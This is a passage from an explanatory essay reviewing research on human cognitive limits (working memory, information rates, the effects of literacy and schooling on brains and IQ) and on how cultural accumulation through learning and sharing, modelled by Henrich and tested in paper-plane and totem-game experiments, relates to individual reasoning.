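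Practice can make chunks much larger. In the most famous case, described in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon read random digits to a student, S.F., at one per second and asked him to repeat them. His span rose from about seven digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months. S.F. was a keen runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then organised these groups into larger ones.

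When Ericsson and his collaborators switched from digits to letters, S.F.'s memory span fell back to about six consonants. His working memory hadn't grown. He had learned to associate digits with things he already knew, such as running times, and to retrieve them from long-term memory, which didn't help with consonants. This is a single case, but the drop would be hard to explain if training had enlarged a general memory store.

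S.F.'s skill gives some support to the cultural objection, because he used learned knowledge to get around a limit of the brain. Experts in other fields can do something similar when they recognise a familiar pattern instead of its separate parts. But such knowledge takes a long time to acquire and helps only with the kind of material the person has practised.

Having the information on display doesn't remove the limit either. The students who could open the original picture arrangement whenever they liked still copied only 5.5 of the 12 pictures correctly after a first look that averaged 14 seconds. An aid lets people look again, but they remember only a few items each time. That is enough for copying, where each picture can be handled separately. It is a bigger problem when someone has to understand how a large number of things fit together, as with the 500 variables in Alex Towell's notebook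 example.

### How quickly people take in and give out information

People can read only one book at a time, even if a library holds millions. Catalogues and search engines help them choose better books, but not read faster. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies put the average speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, so a 90,000-word book takes more than six hours. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that someone who reads two books a week from the age of 8 to the age of 78 will finish 7,280. The British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000.

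Speech has a limit too. Christophe Coupé and colleagues, in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits per second on average, where a *bit* is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to produce more syllables per second, so the overall rates are fairly close.

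Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour in general runs at only about 10 bits per second. They measure how much information a person's actions carry, given what else the person could have done, and divide it by the time taken. They count only differences that affect the result of the task. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

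Zheng and Meister make the same kind of calculation for many other activities:

| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second × 1 bit | 10 |
| Listening to a talk in English | 13 characters a second × 1 bit | 13 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising ones and zeros (record) | 1,467 bits ÷ 300 seconds | 4.9 |
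| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (2018 record) | 226 bits ÷ 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so taking in one means taking in about 65 bits. The solver's hands do little during the inspection, so slow fingers can't explain the result. The last two rows show champions' results, so ordinary people would score lower.

The figure of 10 is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and Coupé's 39 for speech. The estimates for speaking and listening differ by a factor of three even though both involve the same words, probably mainly because the methods differ. Coupé and colleagues allowed for how well each syllable predicts the next, while the figure of one bit per character also reflects what people can guess from much longer stretches of text. But even 50 bits per second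 is tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion that Zheng and Meister estimate the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

Many people find the estimate hard to believe. Some cite photographic memory, but Zheng and Meister reply that anyone who had it would win every memory contest. They mention one report of a person who seemed to take in images at about 100 bits per second, but no one appears to have confirmed it. Others feel they see a whole scene in detail at a glance, which Zheng and Meister call an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and people fill in the rest by moving their eyes.

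The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei has a better objection. He told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he accepts the argument for conscious tasks, which matter most here because reading and using software are mostly conscious work.

People can also think a great deal while conveying information at a low rate. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits, however many positions they considered first. The estimate is better evidence of how fast people can exchange information with their tools than of how much the brain does between those exchanges.

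Tools can still let people do more with each bit. Typing a 20-character search takes an advanced typist two seconds and conveys about 20 bits, but it can set off billions of steps on a computer. The person then has to read the results at the usual speed. A direct connection to the brain might not raise these speeds much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that people who type through a very advanced brain implant may communicate about as fast as they would on the phone. But it notes that the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so nobody has yet tested the prediction properly.

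### Chatbots and unaided skill

A reminder only stores information, but a chatbot can also do the reasoning, so people who rely on one might not learn to reason through a problem themselves. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, students practised a topic after their teacher reviewed it. Each class practised with only books and notes, with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. The students then took an exam without any of these aids.

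| | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127 percent higher | about the same |

The students with the standard chatbot did better in practice, while they had it, but worse on the exam afterwards. Many had just asked it for the answer. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but its very large gain in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

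The trial was large and randomised, but it took place in one school, and the exam came straight after the practice, so it can't show how long the loss lasts. The tutoring version had the correct solutions in its instructions, which makes it hard to tell how much of its advantage came from the hints. GPT-4 also often got the problems wrong. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't give students more reason to work through the problems themselves.

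Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The sample was small and the quiz followed almost immediately, so the study is better evidence about first encounters with a new library than about years of using AI.

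Both trials tested skills that people were still learning. PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* describes a review in which Trent Cash, Megan Kelly, Brooke Macnamara and Evan Risko consider AI's risks to specific learned skills separately from its other risks. That seems right, because missing algebra practice doesn't show that someone's memory or attention has worsened in general.

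Losing an unaided skill is also different from performing worse with the aid. The Turkish students were worse at mathematics without the chatbot but better with it, and the cultural objection is about people who keep their tools. For them, a lost skill matters if the tool fails or if they need the skill to notice its mistakes. An engineer who never learned how a library works may accept faulty code that a colleague who knows the library would reject. Neither trial measured how often this happens, which would require giving both groups the chatbot at the end and comparing their work.

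## How literacy and schooling change brains and test scores

Learning to read changes the brain itself, unlike notebooks and reminders, which store information outside it. If teaching could also enlarge general capacities such as working memory, culture would lift some of the brain's limits directly, and the cultural objection would be stronger than the evidence on external aids suggests. Literacy and schooling bring real gains, but most seem to be in particular skills.

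### How reading takes over part of the visual cortex

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until the last two centuries most people couldn't read, so humans can't have evolved a brain area for it. Yet literate adults have a small region low in the left hemisphere, called the *visual word form area*, that responds strongly to written words. It is in much the same place whichever script they read. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes the main explanation, the *neuronal recycling hypothesis*, which holds that a new skill reuses circuits that already do something similar. Written words would then compete for space with the faces and objects that the visual cortex would otherwise learn to recognise.

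Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, compared 63 adults, of whom 10 couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In better readers, the word area responded more strongly to writing, much of the visual cortex showed stronger responses, and a region that processes speech sounds responded more strongly to speech. However, the word area responded slightly less to faces in better readers.

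Adults who never learned to read usually differ from other adults in other ways too, such as income. Following the same people as they learn avoids much of this problem. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten French six-year-olds six times, about every two months, from the end of kindergarten to the end of their first school year. Eight of them came back a year later. In the scanner, the children saw words, numbers, faces, houses, bodies and everyday objects. They had to press a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared, which kept them looking at the screen without requiring them to read.

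At first the children could read no more than seven words a minute. They averaged 33 by the end of the first year and 59 by the end of the second. In the first two scans, their brains responded to words no differently than to other pictures. A distinct response to words appeared in frontal and temporal areas after about two months of school, and in the word area after about four. Some of the frontal and parietal activity later faded, perhaps because reading took less effort with practice.

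Before the children could read, the future word area responded weakly to pictures of tools. It lay close to the area for faces but didn't overlap it. It kept its weak preference for tools even after it began to respond more strongly to words. The areas for other kinds of picture didn't shrink, and the response to faces in the right hemisphere grew as reading improved. In these children, reading seems to have used cortex that had little other specialised use. But ten children are too few to rule out a small loss, and the study had no comparison group of children who stayed out of school.

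Learning to read can change adults' brains too. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, gave 21 Hindi-speaking adults from two Indian villages six months of reading lessons and compared them with nine who had none. On a short test, the trained group went from reading about one word to seven. In scans taken at rest, activity in their visual cortex had become more closely linked to activity in two deeper structures that help direct the eyes and attention.

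Skeide and colleagues call this reorganisation "massive", which is too strong for the evidence. Their final analysis left out 14 of the 23 people in the untrained group but only 7 of the 28 in the trained group, mostly because people didn't complete the scans, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The untrained group also had no other activity instead of the lessons, so practice with any intricate symbols might have had the same effect. The team found no change in the word area, but scans of people who aren't looking at words are unlikely to reveal one.

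The amount of practice probably matters. *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults* reports that the brain's early electrical response to words grew in 20 German adults after an intensive literacy course, but not in 10 who took a less intensive one.

Any loss from learning to read may be limited to visual habits that get in the way of reading. The visual system normally treats an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps people recognise a cup from either side but doesn't help them tell *b* from *d*. Readers have to unlearn this habit, at least for letters. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, an editorial, also describes a large study of children in which learning to read had no measurable effect on general visual skills.

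### Literacy without schooling

A new response to words shows that someone has gained a skill, but not that they think better in general. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria looked for broader effects in Uzbekistan, where the government was introducing schools and collective farms. He told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who couldn't read refused to draw the conclusion. One man replied that he had seen a black bear and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen.

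Luria also showed people a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. Many peasants insisted on keeping the log, because the tools are useless without it. Of 26 illiterate peasants from remote villages, 21 grouped things only by practical use. All 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped them by category.

Luria published the results only in the 1970s, in *Cognitive Development*, and concluded that social change had transformed the way people reasoned. But some villagers may have been unwilling to accept a stranger's premises. The man who wouldn't discuss bears he hadn't seen was reasoning logically from a rule of his own. And the villagers who gave the answers Luria expected had often gained literacy, schooling and experience of collective farming at about the same time, so we can't tell from his interviews which of these mattered.

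Literacy and schooling don't always go together. *Changed functional connectivity at rest in functional illiterates after extensive literacy training* reports that about 6.2 million adults in Germany can't read and write properly despite several years at school. In the 1970s Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied literacy without schooling among the Vai people of Liberia, who have had their own script, with a sign for each syllable, since the early nineteenth century. People learned it from friends and relatives and used it mainly for letters and records. Other Vai learned to read Arabic through Quranic study or English at school, and many couldn't read at all.

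Scribner and Cole reported in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) that people who read only the Vai script did no better overall than illiterate people on tests of sorting, memory and logic. People who had attended English-language schools did better on some of these tests, most consistently when they had to explain their answers. Other kinds of literacy helped with tasks that resembled their everyday uses. For example, Vai readers were better at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time, and people who had studied the Quran were better at memorising a growing list in order.

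Schooling therefore probably explains more of Luria's results than the ability to read does. However, the Vai study doesn't show how a lifetime of reading books would affect people, because few people had much to read in the Vai script besides letters and records.

### How much a year of school raises IQ

IQ tests have an average score of 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People with more schooling score higher, but this is partly because people who score higher stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 sets of data that used one of three methods to separate the two effects:

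| Comparison | Participants | Average age at the final test | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier scores but different amounts of education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 points |
| People born before and after a change in the law on schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 points |

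The smallest estimate may still be too high. Suppose two 18-year-olds score 110 and only one goes to university. Luck affects any test score, and abler people are more likely to go to university, so the student's 110 is more likely than the other's to be an underestimate. The student would then tend to do better than the other on a later test even if university had no effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* raises this kind of problem and questions whether higher education increases intelligence at all.

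The largest estimate comes from children who were still at school, and nobody seems to have checked whether their gains lasted into adulthood. Some of the tests also covered material taught in class. Scores on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic rose by 6.2 points per year of school, compared with 3.8 points on other tests.

Studies of changes in compulsory schooling laws probably give the best evidence of how schooling affects test scores, because pupils don't choose when the laws change. The gains in those studies showed no sign of fading with age, even among people in their seventies. But the estimates mostly describe pupils who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no good study of whether the gains keep adding up with each extra year, so multiplying any of these figures by twelve years of school would be a mistake.

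In the best-known example of a change in the law, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Because municipalities made the change in different years, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* Brinch and Galloway could compare places that had just changed with places that hadn't, using the military's tests of 107,223 men at about age 19.

Many boys already stayed in school beyond the seventh year, so the reform added only 0.16 years of schooling per man on average. It raised the average IQ by 0.6 points. Dividing 0.6 by 0.16 gives about 3.7 points per extra year of schooling, the figure people usually quote.

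That division assumes that the reform affected IQ only by keeping boys at school longer. But the reform also created a standard academic curriculum, partly in place of short vocational courses, which could have helped boys who would have stayed on anyway. If so, 3.7 is too high for the effect of time at school alone. The estimate falls to 2.4 when the analysis includes men born one year too early for the full reform, some of whom had already attended the new schools. The 0.6-point gain from the reform as a whole doesn't depend on the assumption about time at school.

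### The Flynn effect and its reversal

Average scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, often by around three points a decade. This rise is called the *Flynn effect* after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 countries in 1987. The pace varied. *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* found a rise of about 1.4 points a decade among 11-year-olds born between the 1960s and 1990s. In Norway, Brinch and Galloway estimated a rise of 1.6 points between men born in 1950 and those born in 1958, and attributed over a third of it to the school reform.

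These gains can't mean that general mental ability rose by the same amount. At three points a decade, the average person of a century ago would score 70 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn explained the gains by arguing that modern life, including school, teaches people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases. He used Luria's interviews to show how unnatural such tasks can seem to people without that training.

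The rise in test scores has since stopped or reversed in several countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) that scores in Norway rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers, so changes in which families have children, or in who moves to Norway, can't be the main cause. The length of schooling can't be the main cause of the fall either, because it hadn't decreased. The reversal shows that a culture can lose test-taking skills it has gained, though researchers don't agree on why this happened.

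### Which abilities improve

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *general intelligence*, or *g*, is the statistical factor that reflects this pattern. A pupil can gain IQ points without any change in *g*, for example by learning words that appear in a vocabulary test. If schooling raised *g*, scores should rise on all kinds of tests, with the largest gains on the tests most closely related to *g*.

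Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, looked for this pattern in 1,091 people born in 1936 and living mostly around Edinburgh. Most had taken an intelligence test at school when they were 11, and all took a wider set of ten tests at about 70. The researchers fitted three models, each of which took the score at 11 into account:

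- Education raises *g*, which raises all the scores.
- Education raises *g* and also raises some scores directly.
- Education raises some scores directly and has no effect on *g*.

All three models fitted reasonably well, but the last fitted best. In that model, education improved seven of the ten scores, including those on two reasoning tests. The strongest link was with remembering stories. Education had no detectable effect on the other three scores, which came from tests of *span*, meaning how many digits, letters or locations a person can hold in mind for a moment. Earlier work on the same people had also found no link between education and reaction time. The study therefore suggests that education does little to change two of the brain's more basic limits, speed and working memory.

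However, this wasn't an experiment, and the researchers had only one early test for each person. They also measured the results more than 50 years after most participants had left school, so education might have raised *g* or working memory for a while before the gains faded.

A study of children supports that possibility. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) used the cut-off dates for starting school to compare 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11 who were close in age but in different grades. One year of school raised *crystallised* abilities, such as vocabulary, by the equivalent of 3.3 IQ points. It raised working memory and *fluid* abilities, such as reasoning and speed, by about 2.1 points each. For working memory, a year of school had about twice the effect of being a year older.

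Judd and colleagues also found a rise in *g*, but this contradicts the Edinburgh result less directly than it may seem to. They calculated each child's *g* as a weighted combination of test scores, so it would rise if school improved several separate skills. Ritchie and colleagues used a stricter test, asking whether a change in *g* best explained the pattern of gains.

The two studies differ on working memory. Age is one likely reason, since the children were still at school and the adults had left long before. Schools also give children daily practice at following instructions and keeping track of several things at once, which could improve their scores without any lasting increase in capacity. Judd and colleagues advise caution because they had only one working-memory task.

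Even if the children's gain is real and permanent, it is modest, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. If children typically differ by about one item in how much they can hold in mind, a year of school adds about a seventh of an item.

The Flynn effect shows a similar pattern. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 review which found that scores have risen most on the tests least closely related to *g*. Better reasoning scores can still be very useful to the people who gain them, even if *g* doesn't rise, but they are weak evidence that teaching can keep raising the brain's general capacities.

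### A search for traces in the adult brain

In 1972 Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16, so pupils born on or after 1 September 1957 had to stay for an extra year. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, used this cut-off to look for lasting effects in brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. If the extra year had changed the brain, scans taken about 46 years later should show a sudden jump between people born just before and just after the cut-off.

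The researchers found that the law had no detectable effect on the volume of the brain, the thickness or surface area of its cortex, or three other overall measures. They also found no effect in any of the 66 regions of cortex, 27 bundles of white matter and 18 deeper structures they examined. Each main analysis included about 5,000 people. In a stricter comparison of about 230 people born in August or September 1957, the data on the overall measures were 12 to 18 times more likely if the law had no effect than if it had one.

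School may still affect brain structure. Only about 10 percent of the sample stayed at school longer because of the law, since most would have stayed anyway. If the extra year had enlarged some part of the brain by 1 percent in those people, the two groups would have differed by only 0.1 percent on average. The main analysis corrects for this, but the correction makes its estimates less certain. The brain might also have changed at 16 and then returned to its earlier size, or changed in ways too fine for the scanner to detect.

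The extra year also came late, when nearly all the pupils could already read, so the result doesn't conflict with the scans of French six-year-olds, which tracked brain activity while children learned a new skill. But it is evidence against the idea that each additional year of education adds visibly to the brain.

It also shows that simple correlations can mislead. In the same sample, people with more education had a larger cortical surface, as they did in eight other groups born in different years. Yet the law, which made some people stay in school longer regardless of their background, produced no such difference. Family circumstances or genes may therefore explain much of the correlation. The same caution applies to research on reading and white matter, because *Reading and White Matter Development* (Pınar, Bayat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies of children, 64 of which measured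 the children at only one time.

*Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a much smaller study of men who had died without cognitive decline. Researchers counted the neurons in a brain region important for memory and found no difference between men with at most four years of school and men with at least eight.

### An abacus in the head

Some people learn a tool so well that they no longer need it. Children in parts of Asia learn to add on an abacus, a frame of sliding beads in which each column stands for one digit. After enough practice, they can add by imagining the beads moving, often twitching their fingers as they do. Experts at this technique, called *mental abacus*, can add long lists of numbers faster than most people can type them into a calculator.

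The technique still has to fit within working memory. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied trained children in India and concluded that the children stored each column as a separate visual unit and could manage only about three or four columns at once. That is fewer digits than most people can repeat aloud, so the technique doesn't increase how much they can hold. Its advantage is that each new number changes the picture and replaces the old total. The trained children could also keep calculating fairly well while using words for something else, which untrained people found much harder.

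Barner and his collaborators then ran a three-year randomised trial with 204 Indian schoolchildren, who were five to seven years old at the start. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016) reports that the children who learned mental abacus became better at arithmetic than the control group, but showed no improvement in working memory or other basic abilities. Children who already had good spatial working memory benefited most, whereas reminders narrow the gap between people with good and poor memories.

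## How culture accumulates knowledge, and how much reasoning it needs

Children who learn mental abacus don't have to invent it, because others worked out the technique long ago. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that human cleverness in general comes from sharing information like this, not from the raw power of individual brains. They call a population a *collective brain* when its members learn from one another and so innovate together. In their account, a collective brain innovates faster when it has more members, more varied ways of thinking, and good connections between people.

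If people could build up knowledge just by copying, better brains would add little, which would greatly strengthen the cultural objection. But if each generation also has to reason about what it copies, better brains could speed up the whole process.

### How a population gains or loses a skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built an influential model of this process to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost some of their technology. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that when Europeans arrived, the islanders had about 24 kinds of tool, while mainlanders 200 kilometres away had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 about 3,000 years later.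 Bone tools then disappeared. The islanders' stone tools, meanwhile, slowly improved.

Henrich's model follows a single skill, such as making bone tools, in a population of *N* learners. Each person has a skill score, and in each generation everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can see. A typical learner falls short of that expert by α, which is large for hard-to-learn skills. Learners also make different mistakes and discoveries, and β measures how widely their results spread. Because of this spread, a few end up better than the expert.

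Henrich assumes that the scores follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of very high scores. The tail pulls the average above the most common score by 0.577β. The change in average skill from one generation to the next then follows in three steps:

1. The best of *N* people scores about β ln *N* above the average. (The natural logarithm, ln *N*, rises by 0.69 each time *N* doubles.)
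2. Learners who copy this person lose α − 0.577β on average. The typical loss is α, but the lucky few make up some of it.
3. Subtracting the loss from the expert's lead gives the change in average skill:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

For a skill with α = 5 and β = 1, the expert in a population of 100 is 4.6 points above average and learners lose 4.4 points in copying, so average skill rises by about 0.2 points per generation. In a population of 50, the expert is only 3.9 points above average and learners still lose 4.4 points, so average skill falls by 0.5 points per generation.

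The population keeps the skill if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β therefore works as a measure of how difficult the skill is to maintain:

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 people learning any one craft from each other. He started from a population of 4,000 and left out children, older people and, because men and women did different work, one sex. According to the formula, 800 learners could keep a skill with a difficulty of 7 but not one with a difficulty of 8. A shrinking pool of learners would therefore lose its hardest skills while keeping or even improving its easier ones, which fits the contrast between bone and stone tools. But Henrich didn't measure α or β for any real craft, so the numbers in the table only illustrate the model.

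### What better learners are worth

Raising a skill's difficulty by one multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7. If people became better at learning, so that the difficulty fell from 7 to 6, the number needed to keep the skill going would fall from 616 to 227. Halving the difficulty from 14 to 7 would help as much as multiplying the population by about 1,100.

Better learners would also make faster progress. In the example with 100 people, cutting α from 5 to 4 raises the gain from about 0.2 to 1.2 points per generation. Without better learners, the population would have to grow to about 272 to progress as quickly.

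Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so he doesn't use the model to compare better and worse learners. But he says that α and β depend partly on how people learn, and the mathematics doesn't restrict them to the values found in humans. This complicates the cultural objection. In the model, technology depends mostly on culture and population, but the model also implies that a few better learners could replace a great many ordinary ones.

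Copying more accurately isn't always an improvement, though. If α and β both halve, the population needed stays the same and progress is half as fast. If both fall to zero, everyone copies the expert perfectly, and the skill never fades or improves. In this model, progress depends on people getting different results from the same lesson.

### Objections to the model

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested what happens if skill follows a normal distribution. Extremely skilled people are then rarer, so a larger population brings less benefit. Henrich's result still holds in a weaker form, with a bigger fall in population needed to explain the same loss of skill. If anything, a normal distribution makes better learners more valuable, because it takes even more people to make up for poor learning.

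Vaesen's other, more serious criticism is that Henrich assumes everyone can identify the best person and copy them. This assumption is cautious for explaining a loss, since people who chose worse teachers would lose skills even faster, but generous for explaining progress. Vaesen reran a related model, which Powell and colleagues had used to explain a burst of new technology among early modern humans. When learners chose teachers at random or followed the majority, population size made almost no difference. Even when they preferred skilled teachers, having more than about 250 people brought little benefit.

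Henrich cites field and laboratory evidence that people prefer to copy those who are skilled, successful or prestigious. Vaesen replies that people also tend to conform, and that nobody knows which tendency was stronger among early humans. Either way, a large population helps only if its members can tell who is worth copying, which takes some intelligence.

The archaeology is also in dispute. Some researchers think the fish bones that Henrich takes as evidence of lost fishing skills came from seals' stomachs. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, notes that critics point to small populations with highly complex technologies. Henrich's own comparisons favour the model. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a climate similar to Tasmania's, but they had at least twice the Tasmanians' population and kept in touch with groups to the north.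 They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven tools. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging groups, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest equipment for getting food.

A few cases like these can't settle the question, since island peoples differ in many ways besides the number of people they can learn from. Henrich and Muthukrishna also cite a study of American counties between 1880 and 1940, in which more populous counties produced more patents per person. That supports the general idea but provides little evidence about Tasmania.

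### When more examples don't help

Experiments can vary the number of people someone learns from while keeping other things the same. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) did this with 543 students and paper planes. Most of the students took part in chains of eight generations. Each of them looked at the planes made by one, two or four students in the previous generation, then built one plane. The other students worked alone, and each built eight planes in a row.

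| Number of people to learn from | Change in flight distance from first to last plane |
|---|---|
| None (working alone) | 1.38 metres further |
| One | 1.21 metres further |
| Two | 0.22 metres further |
| Four | 0.23 metres shorter |

The changes for two and four people are small enough that they could be due to chance. So the larger groups did not improve, even though they started with better planes to copy. In every condition, students tended to copy the planes that flew furthest, but they copied less accurately when they had seen more planes.

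Fay and colleagues think the students' working memory was overloaded. The students had to remember each plane's design, folding method and flight distance, and people can hold only about four chunks at a time. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure working memory. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, which could have made them harder to copy.

The students had to look at every plane, good or bad. In earlier experiments where larger groups did better, participants could see everyone's scores and go straight to the best example. Fay and colleagues accept that larger populations may help under conditions like these. Their result doesn't refute Henrich's model, but it shows a difficulty the model leaves out. People have to compare their possible teachers, and one brain can compare only a limited number at once.

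### The totem experiment

Henrich's model doesn't separate lucky mistakes from good ideas, since both add to β. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tried to separate them with a 45-minute computer game. Players began with six basic materials and could combine up to four items at a time. Most combinations produced nothing, but some made new items. A bough, a string and a stone tool made a hand axe, which could cut logs for a totem pole. The six materials allowed 209 combinations, and after four discoveries there were about 1,000. Each new item earned 15 points, and a player's best totem pole earned between 50 and 7,410 points.

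Sixty students played alone and another 60 played in groups of six. Members of a group couldn't talk, but they could look up one another's discoveries and the recipes for them. Derex and Boyd also ran *bots*, simple programs that combined items at random. Some bots worked alone and others worked in groups of six that shared every discovery. The average scores were:

| | Alone | Group of six | Effect of sharing |
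|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 181 | 1,461 | 8 times higher |
| Random-search bots | 51 | 99 | 1.9 times higher |

Seventy percent of the people in groups did at least as well as the best person who played alone. The bots gained much less from sharing, and even people playing alone scored nearly twice as much on average as bots in groups.

The bots never tried the same combination twice, whereas about half of the humans' attempts were repeats, and the bots could use one another's discoveries immediately. The humans still did better because they made better guesses. On their first attempt, the 60 people playing alone tried only 20 of the 209 combinations between them. None of the 20 worked, but the overlap shows that people had similar ideas about what was worth trying. Their success rate then rose as they learned what the items could do.

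These results suggest that reasoning makes shared knowledge more valuable. They look more like *B* × *C* than *B* + *C* in the earlier toy formulas, where *B* is brain power and *C* is culture. The humans in groups did even better than multiplication predicts. They would have averaged only about 350 if sharing had multiplied their scores by 1.9, as it did for the bots.

The scoring probably exaggerates this effect, though, because scores could rise steeply only after a player made the simplest log, which took at least eight discoveries. The bots' group average of 99 is equivalent to between six and seven discoveries, so they typically stopped just before the larger rewards began.

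Derex and Boyd also advise caution because the game suited human intuition. People know from experience that stone and string might make a tool, but the bots didn't. They expect the difference between people and bots to be smaller for a task like building a kayak, where it is harder to see why each step matters. Their experiment also compares human reasoning with no reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much a mind that reasons better than people would gain from sharing.

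Other versions of the game varied the group size and what players could see. Groups of six who could see one another's items but not the recipes averaged 654, and groups of three who could see everything averaged 774. Nobody in either version beat the best person who played alone. In another version, players in groups of six could see only one other player at a time, and the pairs changed every three minutes. These groups averaged 1,275, which is not reliably different from the fully connected groups' average of 1,461.

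People may not need to see everything, because a population that shares too freely can settle on one solution before anyone has developed the alternatives. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. They largely disappeared for a century after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range.

### One person with as much time as a group

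Six people playing together for 45 minutes have six times the working time of one person. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, using the totem game with 570 students. Some students played alone in four 25-minute sessions on different days. Others played one session each, either in groups of two or four, or in chains of four where each student passed their recipes to the next.

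When total time was equal, the people who came back alone did best. After 100 minutes they were about 285 points ahead of the chains, and they also beat the groups of four.

One reason is that every new member of a chain had to learn what earlier members already knew. The recipes passed from one student to the next, but the items did not, so students had to make them again. By the fourth session, students in chains spent 8.7 of their 25 minutes remaking items. Students who played alone had more to remake, but they had practised and took only 3.2 minutes. In the groups, several people often spent time solving the same problem.

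Derex and colleagues still think culture is important. They argue that people solve problems together because one person has limited time and a limited lifespan. Tiredness also limits what one person can do. Students who played alone for 50 minutes without a break tried fewer combinations in the second half, while those who came back on another day kept up their pace.

The experiment is still useful for comparing humans with artificial minds, because it shows what the other people contributed. In this game they mainly supplied extra working time, some of which went on relearning. A single mind that could work for longer without forgetting would avoid much of this relearning. Relearning also takes more time as knowledge accumulates. Derex and colleagues cite theoretical models in which people eventually spend all their time learning what earlier generations discovered, and progress can stall.

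### Do people need to understand what they improve?

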